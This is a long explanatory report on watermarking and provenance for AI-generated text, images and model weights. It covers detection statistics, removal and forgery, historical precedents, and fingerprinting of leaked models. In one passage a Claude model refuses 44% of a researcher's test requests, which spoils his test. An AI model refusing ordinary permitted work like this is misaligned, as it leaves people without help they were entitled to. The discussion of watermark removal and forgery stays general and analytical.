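With two equally likely words this is 0.625, but if the model gives one word a 99% probability, it is only about 0.505. Later rounds add less because earlier rounds remove some of the uncertainty. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Drawing every candidate for 30 rounds would take over a billion draws per word, but software can calculate the odds without drawing them. On one of Google's open models, the watermark slowed text generation by 0.57%.

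In Google DeepMind's tests, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme in texts of the same length, especially when the model had little choice of words. Google DeepMind also describes a detector that gives no answer when the score is unclear, which lowers its error rate but leaves some texts unclassified.

### Text that carries little signal

The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts because chance has less effect on the share of green words. If 65% of the words are green, z is 4.2 for 200 words but only 2.1 for 50, and about one in sixty unmarked texts would score 2.1 or higher. At the same share of green words, doubling the score takes four times as much text.

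The predictability of the text can matter even more. At the green-list strength described above, a text in which many words always fit equally well would reach z = 4 after about 28 words on average, while a text in which the model was 99% sure of every word would need about 13,000.

Factual text is often predictable. Anthropic points out that the next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica". Code often has to be exact too, though comments leave more freedom. Even the detector's owner can't recover a signal from a list of the first hundred prime numbers, because any competent writer would produce the same list.

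Proofreading leaves little trace for a similar reason. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the author's, and the corrections may be too few to make the mark detectable. A translation can carry the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned press officers that "simply" cleaning up a release with Claude could mark it as AI text. That risk is much greater if Claude rewrites or translates the release than if it only proofreads it.

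Progress in AI may make marking text harder. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to vary less in their choice of next word, and that training on human feedback can reduce this variety further. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured their detection rate on an early model with 1.3 billion parameters, so it may be too optimistic for current models.

### Whether marking makes the text worse

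When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, some users said they would cancel their subscriptions. One objection was that a watermark influences word choice and so must make the writing worse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises the replies. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking, said that quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 200 tokens, or 150 words. Her fellow chair Dino Pedreschi agreed, and a European Commission spokesperson also rejected the objection.

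The objection is partly right about green lists, which push the model towards words it would otherwise have chosen less often. It doesn't apply to every watermark, because Aaronson's scheme and the usual form of SynthID-Text leave the probabilities alone and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as varied, but someone who knows pi can later recognise the sequence.

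The probabilities stay the same only on average over all possible seeds, though, and a company that keeps one key will get the same seed whenever the same four words recur. Within a single answer, SynthID-Text switches off the watermark when a sequence of words repeats. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of variety across answers, so a user who asks for ten versions of a slogan may get ten that are slightly more alike than they would be without the watermark. Google can also choose a stronger form of the watermark that is easier to detect but reduces quality.

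Google tested the usual form of watermark on users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent equal random shares of requests to a watermarked and an unmarked model, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The proportion of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model but were small enough to be chance. In a separate study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other measures.

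This is good evidence that people chatting with Gemini didn't notice a difference. But a thumbs-up is a crude measure and would probably not reveal a rare mistake in a long program. The tests also covered only Google's models and settings. Anthropic says its own tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its announcement gives no figures. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites studies that found other watermarks made models less useful or worse at following instructions. Outsiders can't determine whether Claude's watermark has such effects, because they would need the same model without it.

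Concern about quality was probably not the main reason for the anger. In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) notes that Google had marked Gemini's text since 2024 with almost no controversy. He thinks Claude's users mostly feared that a mark would expose and discredit them. Bergmann writes for IBM, which has also signed the EU code, but the comparison with Gemini is still fair.

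### Marks in images and notes on files

A picture has far more room for a signal than a page of text. In a simple image watermark, a secret key assigns a plus or a minus to every pixel, and a program makes the pixel slightly brighter or darker to match. To find the mark, the detector multiplies each pixel's brightness, measured from the picture's average, by its sign and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses nearly cancel. In a marked one, the total is higher by

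z = a√N / σ

standard deviations, where a is the change made to each pixel, N is the number of pixels and σ is how much the brightness varies across the picture. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255. For a picture of a million pixels with σ = 50, changing each pixel by a single step gives a z of 20, much stronger evidence than 130 green words out of 200.

Cropping an image removes some of this signal, and resizing it moves the pixels out of line with the pattern. Developers of newer systems therefore often train one neural network to add a mark and another to recognise it in damaged copies. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes adding Google's SynthID to the pixels of OpenAI's images because the mark can survive a screenshot.

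Under the C2PA standard for signed metadata, the program that makes an image calculates a short digest of the file, adds it to the metadata, and signs all of the metadata with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the metadata, and can recalculate the digest to see whether the file has changed, without needing a secret detector. The signature also makes the metadata much better evidence than unsigned text, which anyone could have typed into the file.

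An exact copy of the file keeps both the note and the watermark. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing, changing the file format or taking a screenshot can remove or break the note. The watermark may survive these because it is part of the picture, but it carries less information than the note. It makes sense to use both because they fail in different circumstances.

Copying a paragraph out of a PDF leaves behind the note attached to the file, but a text watermark is copied with the words. It would even survive someone retyping them, though editing and paraphrasing weaken it.

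Anthropic attaches C2PA credentials to supported files that Claude makes, such as PNG and JPEG images, but does not describe any watermark in the pixels. A screenshot of a chart that Claude drew may therefore carry no mark. OpenAI's checking tool gives an inconclusive result when it finds neither credentials nor a watermark.

### What companies had deployed by December 2026

Anthropic's first watermarked Claude models were Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. By early December, it listed 19 marked models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The EU's rules required companies to mark older models by 2 December. On six of the older models on the list, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic marks text worldwide, including text from Claude models that customers use through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because it has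 no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe.

Outsiders have struggled to confirm that the mark is there. In September, Desyatirikov ran a published test for hidden watermarks on Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and detected none. He showed on an open model that a small difference in how a company sets up SynthID-Text could make the test miss a working watermark. A redesigned test did find an unusual pattern in Fable's word choices that was missing from two Claude models Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to break the rules he had set in advance, so he called the result inconclusive.

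Anthropic later marked the other two models, and one of them then showed a pattern of the same size without refusing anything. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but this isn't proof, because an unmarked open model also produced a pattern that large. A firm answer requires access to Anthropic's detector.

Google applies SynthID to images, audio and video as well as text. Aaronson complained in late 2025 that Google had been "stingy" with access to its text detector, so the watermark was of little use to colleagues who wanted to know whether students were cheating.

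OpenAI began attaching C2PA notes to images in 2024. It added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio that July. Its public checking tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs. In October 2026, four years after Aaronson's proposal, OpenAI announced a text watermark for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reported that the watermark would reach users in the EU over the following weeks. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can choose to turn it on, according to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026).

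Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its text watermark, textGrain, "matched or exceeded" rivals such as SynthID. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to the detector first. The rollout started in Europe, so ChatGPT text without a watermark may have come from a user elsewhere.

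About 190 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Cohere, have signed the EU code. Signatories promise to mark content, so the number doesn't show how much of their output already carries a mark. Membership of the C2PA coalition, which had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, is a similarly loose guide to how much content is marked. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's marks don't help identify images from makers who don't take part. Dathathri and colleagues make a similar point about open-weight models, whose makers have little power to enforce a watermark once other people run them.

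### Which provider, but not which user

Claude's watermark does not identify a person, organisation or chat, because the key produces the same kind of pattern for everyone. SynthID-Text, as Dathathri and colleagues published it, produces only a single score that is compared with a threshold. Neither is designed to trace individual accounts, unlike the scheme by Cohen and colleagues.

Signed notes contain more, but the published examples still don't name the user. In a sample result from OpenAI, the note on an image lists the company that issued it, the model, and the time to the second. Anthropic says its notes on files contain no identifying information.

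The time and model given in the note could still help identify someone. Printer dots recorded only a machine and a time, but an employer could compare them with its print log. An AI company that kept records of the images it made could likewise check which accounts were active at the exact second given in the note. A text watermark doesn't include a time, so the company would have to search its records for the passage itself.

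Aaronson preferred watermarking to routinely searching such records. He argued that even answering whether a model wrote a given text could reveal what other people had used it for. A watermark detector avoids this because it needs only the text and the key.

The company that owns the model may not have the records needed to identify who typed a request. Many people use Claude through another firm's product, where the watermark is the same as in Anthropic's own app. Anthropic's logs might then lead only to the firm's account, and finding the person would depend on what records that firm had kept.

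## How reliably marks in AI output can be detected, removed or forged

The closest precedent for testing AI watermarks is a public contest in 2000, in which the music industry invited anyone to remove hidden marks from songs. One team succeeded by the organisers' own test, then received a legal warning when it tried to publish its findings.

### The music industry's challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) brought together more than 180 music, electronics and technology companies. They wanted music players to check songs for a hidden mark and block prohibited copying. In September 2000, SDMI asked the public to attack six technologies it was considering, four of which were watermarks.

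According to EFF's *First Amended Felten Complaint* (2001), entrants in the SDMI contest could download sample songs, with and without marks, and upload altered versions to a server that checked whether the mark was gone. Craver, Wu and colleagues (2001) note in *Reading Between the Lines* that SDMI gave them no documentation and no direct access to the detector. SDMI offered up to $10,000 for each successful attack, but anyone who took the money had to keep the attack secret.

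Ed Felten led a team from Princeton, Rice and Xerox. The server's results confirmed that the team had defeated all four watermarks. The team thought it had also beaten one of the other two technologies, but SDMI's test for that one was faulty and returned no result. The researchers turned down the prize so that they could publish.

SDMI's own count was much lower. Three watermarks were still in the contest by November, and attacks on all three had passed the server's test. Salon's *SDMI* (2000) reports that two of the three watermarks nevertheless survived further tests, which checked sound quality and whether the attacks could be repeated. According to the trade publication HITS Daily Double, SDMI paid two entrants $5,000 each for defeating the same technology.

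Both counts could be right, since an attack that ruins the music or works on only one sample is of little use to a pirate. But SDMI ran the extra tests itself, and its rules made its decisions final, so outsiders couldn't check whether the two watermarks had survived.

A scientific workshop accepted the team's paper for April 2001. Early that month Matthew Oppenheim, SDMI's secretary and an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), wrote to Felten. He warned that publishing could expose the team to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that protects copy locks. He added that one of the watermarks, made by the company Verance, was already in commercial use. Verance then asked for 25 changes to the paper, more than half of them about technologies that apparently belonged to its competitors. The team withdrew the paper.

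In June the researchers asked a federal court to declare that they could publish. RIAA and SDMI (2001) told the judge that they had repeatedly said publicly that they did not intend to sue. The paper appeared at another conference in August, and the court dismissed the case in November. EFF says the team did not appeal because it had received assurances that nobody would repeat the threats.

SDMI never chose a new technology. In May 2001 it announced that there was "no consensus" for any combination of the proposals, TWICE reported. SDMI kept Verance's existing watermark, according to Stereophile's *Verance Reconfirmed as SDMI Standard*, although Oppenheim's letter had named that watermark among the technologies in the challenge. SDMI then dropped a meeting planned for September and indefinitely postponed the review of its future, according to TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones A Reevaluation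 Of Its Future*.

The contest may have hastened SDMI's end but probably wasn't the main cause. CBS News' *Digital Music Protection Plan Fizzles* blames the pace of technical change, rivalry between record labels, and electronics companies' impatience to start selling players.

### A detector in every Blu-ray player

Verance later developed Cinavia, a watermark hidden in film soundtracks. Blu-ray players have had to check for it since February 2012 (Philips, *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?*, 2017).

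The mark carries one code for films meant only for professional equipment, such as cinema projectors, and another for films sold to consumers. If a home player finds the cinema code, it can stop the film, because the code shows that the soundtrack came from a cinema release. If it finds the consumer code on an unauthorised copy, it can mute the sound. Verance designed the mark to survive copying, conversion to other formats and recording with a camcorder.

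*Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* explains that engineers add the Cinavia mark while preparing the soundtrack, not during each showing. Cinavia therefore identifies the kind of release but not the cinema, unlike the marks that investigators use to trace recordings.

Because every player contained a detector, Verance didn't have to examine suspect copies itself, but anyone with a player could test whether an altered copy still triggered the detector. By August 2013, eighteen months after the requirement took effect, a software company had published an account of how to find and remove the mark. A copy that a Blu-ray player refuses will also still play on any device that doesn't check for the mark.

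When detectors are this common, false alarms also harm ordinary customers. *Copyright and DRM* describes a hypothetical player that wrongly finds a "no-copy" mark in a video of a child's birthday party, so the parents need a pirate player to watch it. Correct detections can also be unwelcome, as Cinavia's website warns that players may restrict home movies that use a protected soundtrack.

### Who should hold the detector

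If a company keeps its detector secret, outsiders can't measure how often it is wrong, and someone accused because of its results can't run the test again. Releasing the detector lets outsiders check it, but people who want to defeat the mark can also use it to see whether they have succeeded.

As a compromise, SDMI kept its detector private but let people submit files to it. The server's responses showed attackers when an attack had worked, which gave them much of the benefit of an open detector. Other outsiders gained little because they still couldn't examine the detector or correct its faults. Companies can make such a service safer by limiting how often people can use it. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a passage of the EU code that encourages such limits.

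A mark that anyone could detect but only its owner could insert would avoid the dilemma. Such a mark is hard to put inside a picture, because embedding a signature changes the picture it is supposed to authenticate. Signing only the picture's main features avoids that problem, but small changes to the picture may then defeat the detector.

How much secrecy matters depends on what the detector is for. A company that only filters its own training data can safely keep the detector secret, but a university that disciplines students needs to know the detector's error rate, preferably from someone other than the company that sells the AI. An independent laboratory could measure the error rate without publishing the detector, though students would have to trust the laboratory.

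### Three text watermarks tested as evidence

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, July 2026) examines whether three text watermarks would be good enough for a US court. It applies the questions federal judges ask about a technique: can it be tested, have other experts reviewed it, is its error rate known, do standards govern its use, and does the field accept it?

The study tested three watermarking methods. The first was Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list method, in which the favoured words change with the previous word. The second used a single fixed green list, and the third was Google's SynthID-Text. All three implementations came from a public research toolkit, so the results don't measure Google's own system. The study didn't test Claude's or OpenAI's watermark.

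For each method, the researchers generated 30 marked texts from 15 prompts and ran the detector on them. They then had a small AI model paraphrase the texts many times and kept only the versions that an automated measure scored as close in meaning to the original. They also ran the detectors on paraphrases of human writing, which should contain no mark.

| Watermark | Marked texts missed before any editing | Paraphrases that lost a detectable mark | Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged |
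|---|---|---|---|
| Changing green list | 21 of 30 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Fixed green list | 25 of 30 | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text, public version | 24 of 30 | 58 of 59 | 10 of 184 |

The high rates of missed detection are mostly unsurprising, because each text was only 50 tokens long. At a threshold of z = 4, 80% of the words in a 50-token text have to be green, compared with about 65% in a 200-token text. According to *Provenance, Not Proof*, an article from the United Nations University, the EU code doesn't require watermarks in texts shorter than 200 tokens, which is four times the length of the texts in the study.

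SynthID-Text's detector returned an uncertain result for all 24 texts it missed. In court, an uncertain result is much less dangerous than a false finding that a text has no mark, but it is no more useful to someone trying to prove that AI wrote the text.

After paraphrasing, 199 of 200 texts lost their marks. But the 200 paraphrases came from only 20 originals, because the detectors had recognised just nine, five and six of the originals. Short texts that barely pass the detection threshold are also easy to push back below it. The figures are good evidence that short passages lose their marks when reworded, but they don't show how often a long report would.

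Longer or clearer marks also appear vulnerable. Tamim and Khan cite a larger study by Liang and colleagues, in which SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% on unedited text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. In the same study, the green-list method detected 86% of altered texts from one model but only 33% from another. A court would therefore need an error rate specific to the model and kind of text in the case.

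Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods fully met only two of the five criteria, testability and expert review. Courts and companies could fix some of the failures by agreeing on standards for handling watermark evidence, but no standard would restore a mark that someone had removed by paraphrasing the text.

The researchers also built a 60-point checklist for judging whether a watermark was ready for court. The fixed green list scored exactly 40, enough to count as conditionally ready, even though the detector had missed 25 of its 30 texts. Tamim and Khan admit this is a weakness of the checklist. A regulator that certified watermarks by adding up points for documentation, repeatability and similar qualities could likewise approve one that its detector usually misses.

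### What a 5.4% false alarm rate would mean

SynthID-Text raised false alarms on ten of 184 texts, a rate of 5.4% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 9.7%). The interval may be too narrow if several of the paraphrases came from the same original. One of the ten false alarms was on a standard typing-test sentence.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays with a detector that has this error rate. An AI with the watermark wrote 100 of them and students wrote the other 900. If π is the share of marked essays, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of accusations that are false is

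(1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πd].

The detector flags about 49 of the 900 human essays. If it finds only 20% of the 100 marked essays, as in the study, it flags 20 of them, and 71% of the accusations are false. At a detection rate of 99.8%, it finds nearly all the marked essays but still flags the same 49 human ones, so a third of the accused students are innocent.

Even if a detector caught nearly every marked essay, it could flag only about one in 900 human essays if false accusations were to make up just 1% of all accusations. A company can get closer to that rate by raising the detection threshold, but the detector will then miss more marked essays.

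The 5.4% figure may not apply to real essays, which are much longer than 50 tokens and so less affected by chance. Google may also use different settings, and the human texts in the study had been through a paraphrasing program. The green-list detectors raised no false alarms on 237 texts, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate as high as 1.6%.

### Why forgery matters more for attribution

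UNU reports that researchers at ETH Zurich forged watermarks on human-written text with more than 80% success, for under $50. Forgery is a bigger problem than removal for anyone trying to attribute a text. An investigator learns nothing from a text whose mark has been removed and so accuses nobody, but a forged mark is apparently strong evidence against the wrong AI company, or against a student who wrote the text unaided.

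The possibility of forgery also makes genuine marks weaker evidence, because a company whose model wrote a harmful text can suggest that someone forged the mark. Signed metadata is harder to forge, but it may be missing when an investigator needs it.

For filtering, by contrast, removal matters more than forgery. A platform that wants to label AI text loses little if someone occasionally forges a mark on a human post, but it will fail to label a lot of AI text if many people remove the marks.

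### Removal tools that nobody could check

Within days of Anthropic announcing Claude's watermark in August 2026, developers offered tools they said would remove it. On 13 August, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reported that one project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had more than 4,500 stars, which users give to projects that interest them. Six days later, *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the most popular tool had over 14,000. US searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen by 60% in a week.

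These numbers show only that people were interested in the tools. Anthropic had not released a detector, so neither the developers nor their users could tell whether the tools worked. Many of the tools removed only metadata or hidden characters, but the watermark is in Claude's choice of words. SC Media reported that the developer of one popular tool admitted it couldn't yet remove that watermark. By the time of Stanciuc's article, his tool also rewrote the text, but it still didn't guarantee that the watermark was gone.

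Anthropic's secrecy therefore had an advantage, because people who bought a removal tool couldn't tell whether it worked. SC Media also warned that the tools could be a security risk. But the secrecy made it harder for researchers to confirm that the watermark existed. Even now that approved organisations can use the detector, most people who want to test a removal tool can't.

The developer of the most popular tool said he supported attribution but objected to this method. He complained that the watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing", because it can appear whether Claude wrote a text or only helped to edit it. Anthropic itself warns against reading the mark as proof of authorship, so the complaint is about readers who will do so anyway. Removing marks from some texts won't correct those readers.

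### Whether most people will bother

Edwards, an honorary professor at Glasgow University, thinks removal tools won't make Claude's watermark useless. She argues that most people will accept a mark that a company adds automatically and won't use dubious apps to remove it. She expects dishonest users to evade marks and some opponents of labelling to choose services that don't add them.

The history of DVDs supports her, since disc sales held up for years after free copying programs appeared. Text watermarks also have an advantage over film locks. A single unlocked film could supply everyone, but removing the mark from one essay leaves every other essay marked, so each user has to decide whether removing the mark is worth the effort.

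That helps anyone who wants to measure how much text a company's AI produces, or keep most of it out of a training set. It helps investigators less, because the people they most want to find have the strongest reasons to remove the mark. A student who had Claude write a whole essay may remove it, while one who openly used Claude to translate her own notes may leave it in. A university that punishes everyone whose work contains the mark could therefore catch mainly students who weren't trying to hide anything.

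Edwards offers no data on how many people will use the tools, and August's surge in searches may have come mostly from curiosity. Her argument also covers only deliberate removal, but some marks will disappear because people often reword, shorten and combine texts for ordinary reasons.

She is more worried about what courts and platforms will infer from marks. Lawyers will cite the existence of removal tools to cast doubt on watermark evidence, while consumer authorities may treat the use of one as evidence of deception. She compares a watermark to a car's registration, which is a useful place to start investigating an accident but doesn't settle who was responsible, because the registered keeper may not have been driving.

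Platforms could also start treating marked text as suspect, or unmarked text as untrustworthy. Edwards cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark, as opposed to labelling it. She expects some eventually will.

### Text from models that add no mark

Even if every major online service watermarks its output, someone who wants unmarked AI text can get it from an open-weight model instead of removing a watermark. The program that picks each word adds the watermark, and people who download the weights run that program themselves, so they can choose one that adds no mark.

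Better detectors can't close this gap. If marked models produce a share c of all AI text, and detectors recognise a share d of that, the share of AI text they find is

c × d.

In the university example, suppose 40 of the 100 AI-written essays came from models that don't mark their output. Even a perfect detector of marks would find only the other 60. It couldn't distinguish the 40 unmarked essays from those students wrote themselves, so the university couldn't treat the absence of a mark as proof that a student wrote the essay.

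Film studios could attach conditions to the keys that DVD player manufacturers needed. The developer of an open-weight model can also require watermarks in its licence, but people who already have the weights can run the model without the developer's help. The requirement would mainly bind businesses that the developer can identify and sue.

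## Tracing leaked and copied model weights

A company that wants to protect its weights has to notice when someone takes a copy, recognise its model when someone else runs it, and find out who leaked it. Researchers have made the most progress on recognising copied models. If they have the weights of two models, they can often show that both came from the same original. The table lists the main methods.

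| Method | What the investigator needs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| A different mark in each issued copy | The leaked weights, or answers if the mark is a planted answer | Whose copy leaked |
| Planted questions and answers | Permission to put questions to the model | The model descends from the marked one |
| Similar answers | Many short answers from both models | The two models behave alike |
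| Similar weights | Both sets of weights | The models may share an ancestor |
| Independence test | Both sets of weights | The models did not start from separate random weights |

### Noticing that a copy has left

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a company may not notice that someone has stolen its model weights. A model fingerprint doesn't help until somebody finds a suspect model to test. Before then, the company has to monitor who opens or copies the files and how much data leaves its network.

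Large models take longer to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If the servers holding it can send out only 10 megabits per second, copying the whole model takes about 31 hours, which gives the company some time to notice and stop it.

After security incidents in 2026, AI companies reported that nobody had taken their weights, or that they had seen no sign of it. Fingerprinting could not have established this, because there was no suspect model to examine. The companies' conclusions had to rest on records of who accessed the systems storing the weights, and are only as reliable as those records. Poor printer logs similarly limited the US Supreme Court's leak investigation.

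A company can't monitor copies on other people's machines in this way. The two best-known language model leaks both began with copies the developer had chosen to hand out.

### LLaMA and miqu

In 2023 Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and copies soon spread to people it had not approved. A list of approved researchers narrows the search for the leaker, but it can't identify that person unless each researcher's copy is different.

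Later that year Meta let the public download the next version, Llama 2. A commenter in *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak, but gave no evidence.

The other leak came from Mistral, the French AI company. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model used Mistral's prompt format and came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark. People guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model means rounding its weights so it can run on less powerful computers.

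Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the leak was an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and said the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

Mensch didn't say how the watermark worked or whether it had identified the customer. It may have, but Mistral had so few customers that it could also have found the source by asking them, or the employee may have admitted it. A watermark would normally have identified only the customer, so Mistral probably had other evidence about the employee.

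The leak had few visible consequences. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mistral appeared to have no plans to get the model taken down, and Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". When another user asked for the model to be removed, others promised to upload it again or share it by torrent. Mistral couldn't revoke the copies, but the loss was smaller because the company already had better models.

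### Marks added before release

The most direct way to trace a copy is to change its weights slightly, in a different pattern for each recipient. If a copy leaks, the company can subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and look for a recipient's pattern in what remains. The pattern has to be strong enough to stand out from changes caused by further training, but not so strong that it makes the model worse. If recipients might combine their copies, the patterns also need to follow a code designed to resist collusion, such as Tardos's.

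This doesn't work if a thief keeps the weights on a private server and sells access to the model. For that case, a company can train its model to give a particular answer to a secret question, then ask the suspect service that question. Planting a different answer in each copy could also show whose copy was stolen.

*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) tested two earlier ways of planting answers to chosen questions in four open-weight models, each with seven or eight billion weights. The models gave the planted answer to between 90% and 100% of the questions. To use such a result as evidence, a company should be able to prove that it chose the questions and answers before the dispute. Otherwise it could find an odd answer in a rival's model and claim to have planted it.

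Xu and colleagues' own method makes a model memorise ordinary texts instead of strange answers. They trained each model on 100 texts from a collection of news stories. A model usually gives a text it has memorised a higher probability than slightly reworded versions of that text. The investigator measures this difference in the suspect model, then corrects for the same difference in a reference model trained on other texts of the same kind.

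This method recognised 97% to 100% of the planted texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5% of unfamiliar ones. An investigator testing 100 planted texts would therefore expect about 97 or more matches from a marked model and about five from an unmarked one. But the investigator needs to see the probabilities the suspect model assigns to words, and many services return only text.

The collections Xu and colleagues used are public, so another developer's model might have memorised the same texts without being a copy. The method allows a company to avoid this problem by planting private texts.

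All these success rates come from models that nobody had altered after marking. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that a determined adversary could defeat ten recent fingerprinting schemes that rely on a model's answers, while keeping the model useful. A company should therefore not treat a failure to find its fingerprint as proof that a suspect model isn't a copy.

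### Recognising a model by its answers

Models' outputs also contain patterns that nobody planted. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max returned 42 all thirty times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used such patterns to fingerprint 165 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

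He asked each model for random numbers, letters, colours, cities and similar things in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. That made 40 combinations of question and language, and he put each of them to most models 30 times. The whole survey cost $34.44. If one model gives answer i with frequency pᵢ and another gives it with frequency qᵢ, the distance between them on that question is

½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ),

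where mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. For example, if one model always says 42 and the other says 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the distance is about 0.31.

Averaged over all the questions, two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14, and answers from two different models by 0.46. Bruckner could set a threshold that rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. Those error rates are low enough for a cheap check on whether a provider is running the model it advertises. They are less suitable for searching the market for a stolen model, because a company that compared its model with the 164 others would get about 12 false matches.

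Some matches are much closer than the threshold requires. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the service's answers differed from an open-weight Qwen model's by only 0.141. Answers from a single model usually differ from each other by about that much. Bruckner reports this as a statistical finding and doesn't accuse anyone of fraud. Qwen's weights were free to download, so the match isn't evidence of a leak.

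Retraining can hide a model's ancestry from this kind of test. NVIDIA built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. Overall, Bruckner's method assigned 59.5% of models to the right family, compared with 18.4% by chance.

Distinguishing closely related models can also be hard. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested whether software could identify which of two sibling models had written a text. The software separated some pairs easily but did only slightly better than chance on others. A company trying to identify which version of its model had leaked might therefore need to examine the leaked weights.

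### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. A few days later, a group calling itself Honest AGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) based the accusation on a simple comparison of the two models' weights.

Each layer of a language model contains four matrices, or tables of weights, that help the model relate each word to earlier ones. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread. This gave them a curve for each type of matrix, showing how the spread changed from the first layer to the last. For the four types of matrix, the correlations between Pangu's curve and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

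They reported that most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and even closely related ones rarely exceeded 0.8. They therefore concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means expanding it into a mixture of experts, a larger model that uses only some of its parts for each word. As a check, they showed that Alibaba's own upcycled model, Qwen1.5-MoE, kept curves similar to those of the smaller model it came from.

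Huawei said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Critics had also found a notice in the published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that it had reused some open-source code and marked it as the licences required (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused Alibaba's code, but that code can also run a model trained from scratch.

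The accusation soon disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* noted that an archived copy was still available. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that commenters on Chinese developer forums argued that standard deviations were not enough to show copying. Alibaba had not commented at that point.

Later evidence supports the critics of the method. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, applied it to 27 pairs of models that different organisations had trained independently. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored higher than Pangu and Qwen. The highest, 0.956, was for Llama 2 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pangu and Qwen's score of 0.927 is therefore not strong evidence of copying on its own. Yoon and colleagues found lower scores, perhaps partly because they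 compared a different set of models.

It doesn't clear Huawei either. Chen and colleagues also tested 20 pairs in which one model was known to come from the other, and all of them scored at least 0.997. Pangu scored lower, but most of the known descendants had probably had far less extra training. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, which might have weakened a resemblance to Qwen. Pangu's score falls between those of the known descendants and those of most unrelated models, so it doesn't settle whether Pangu came from Qwen.

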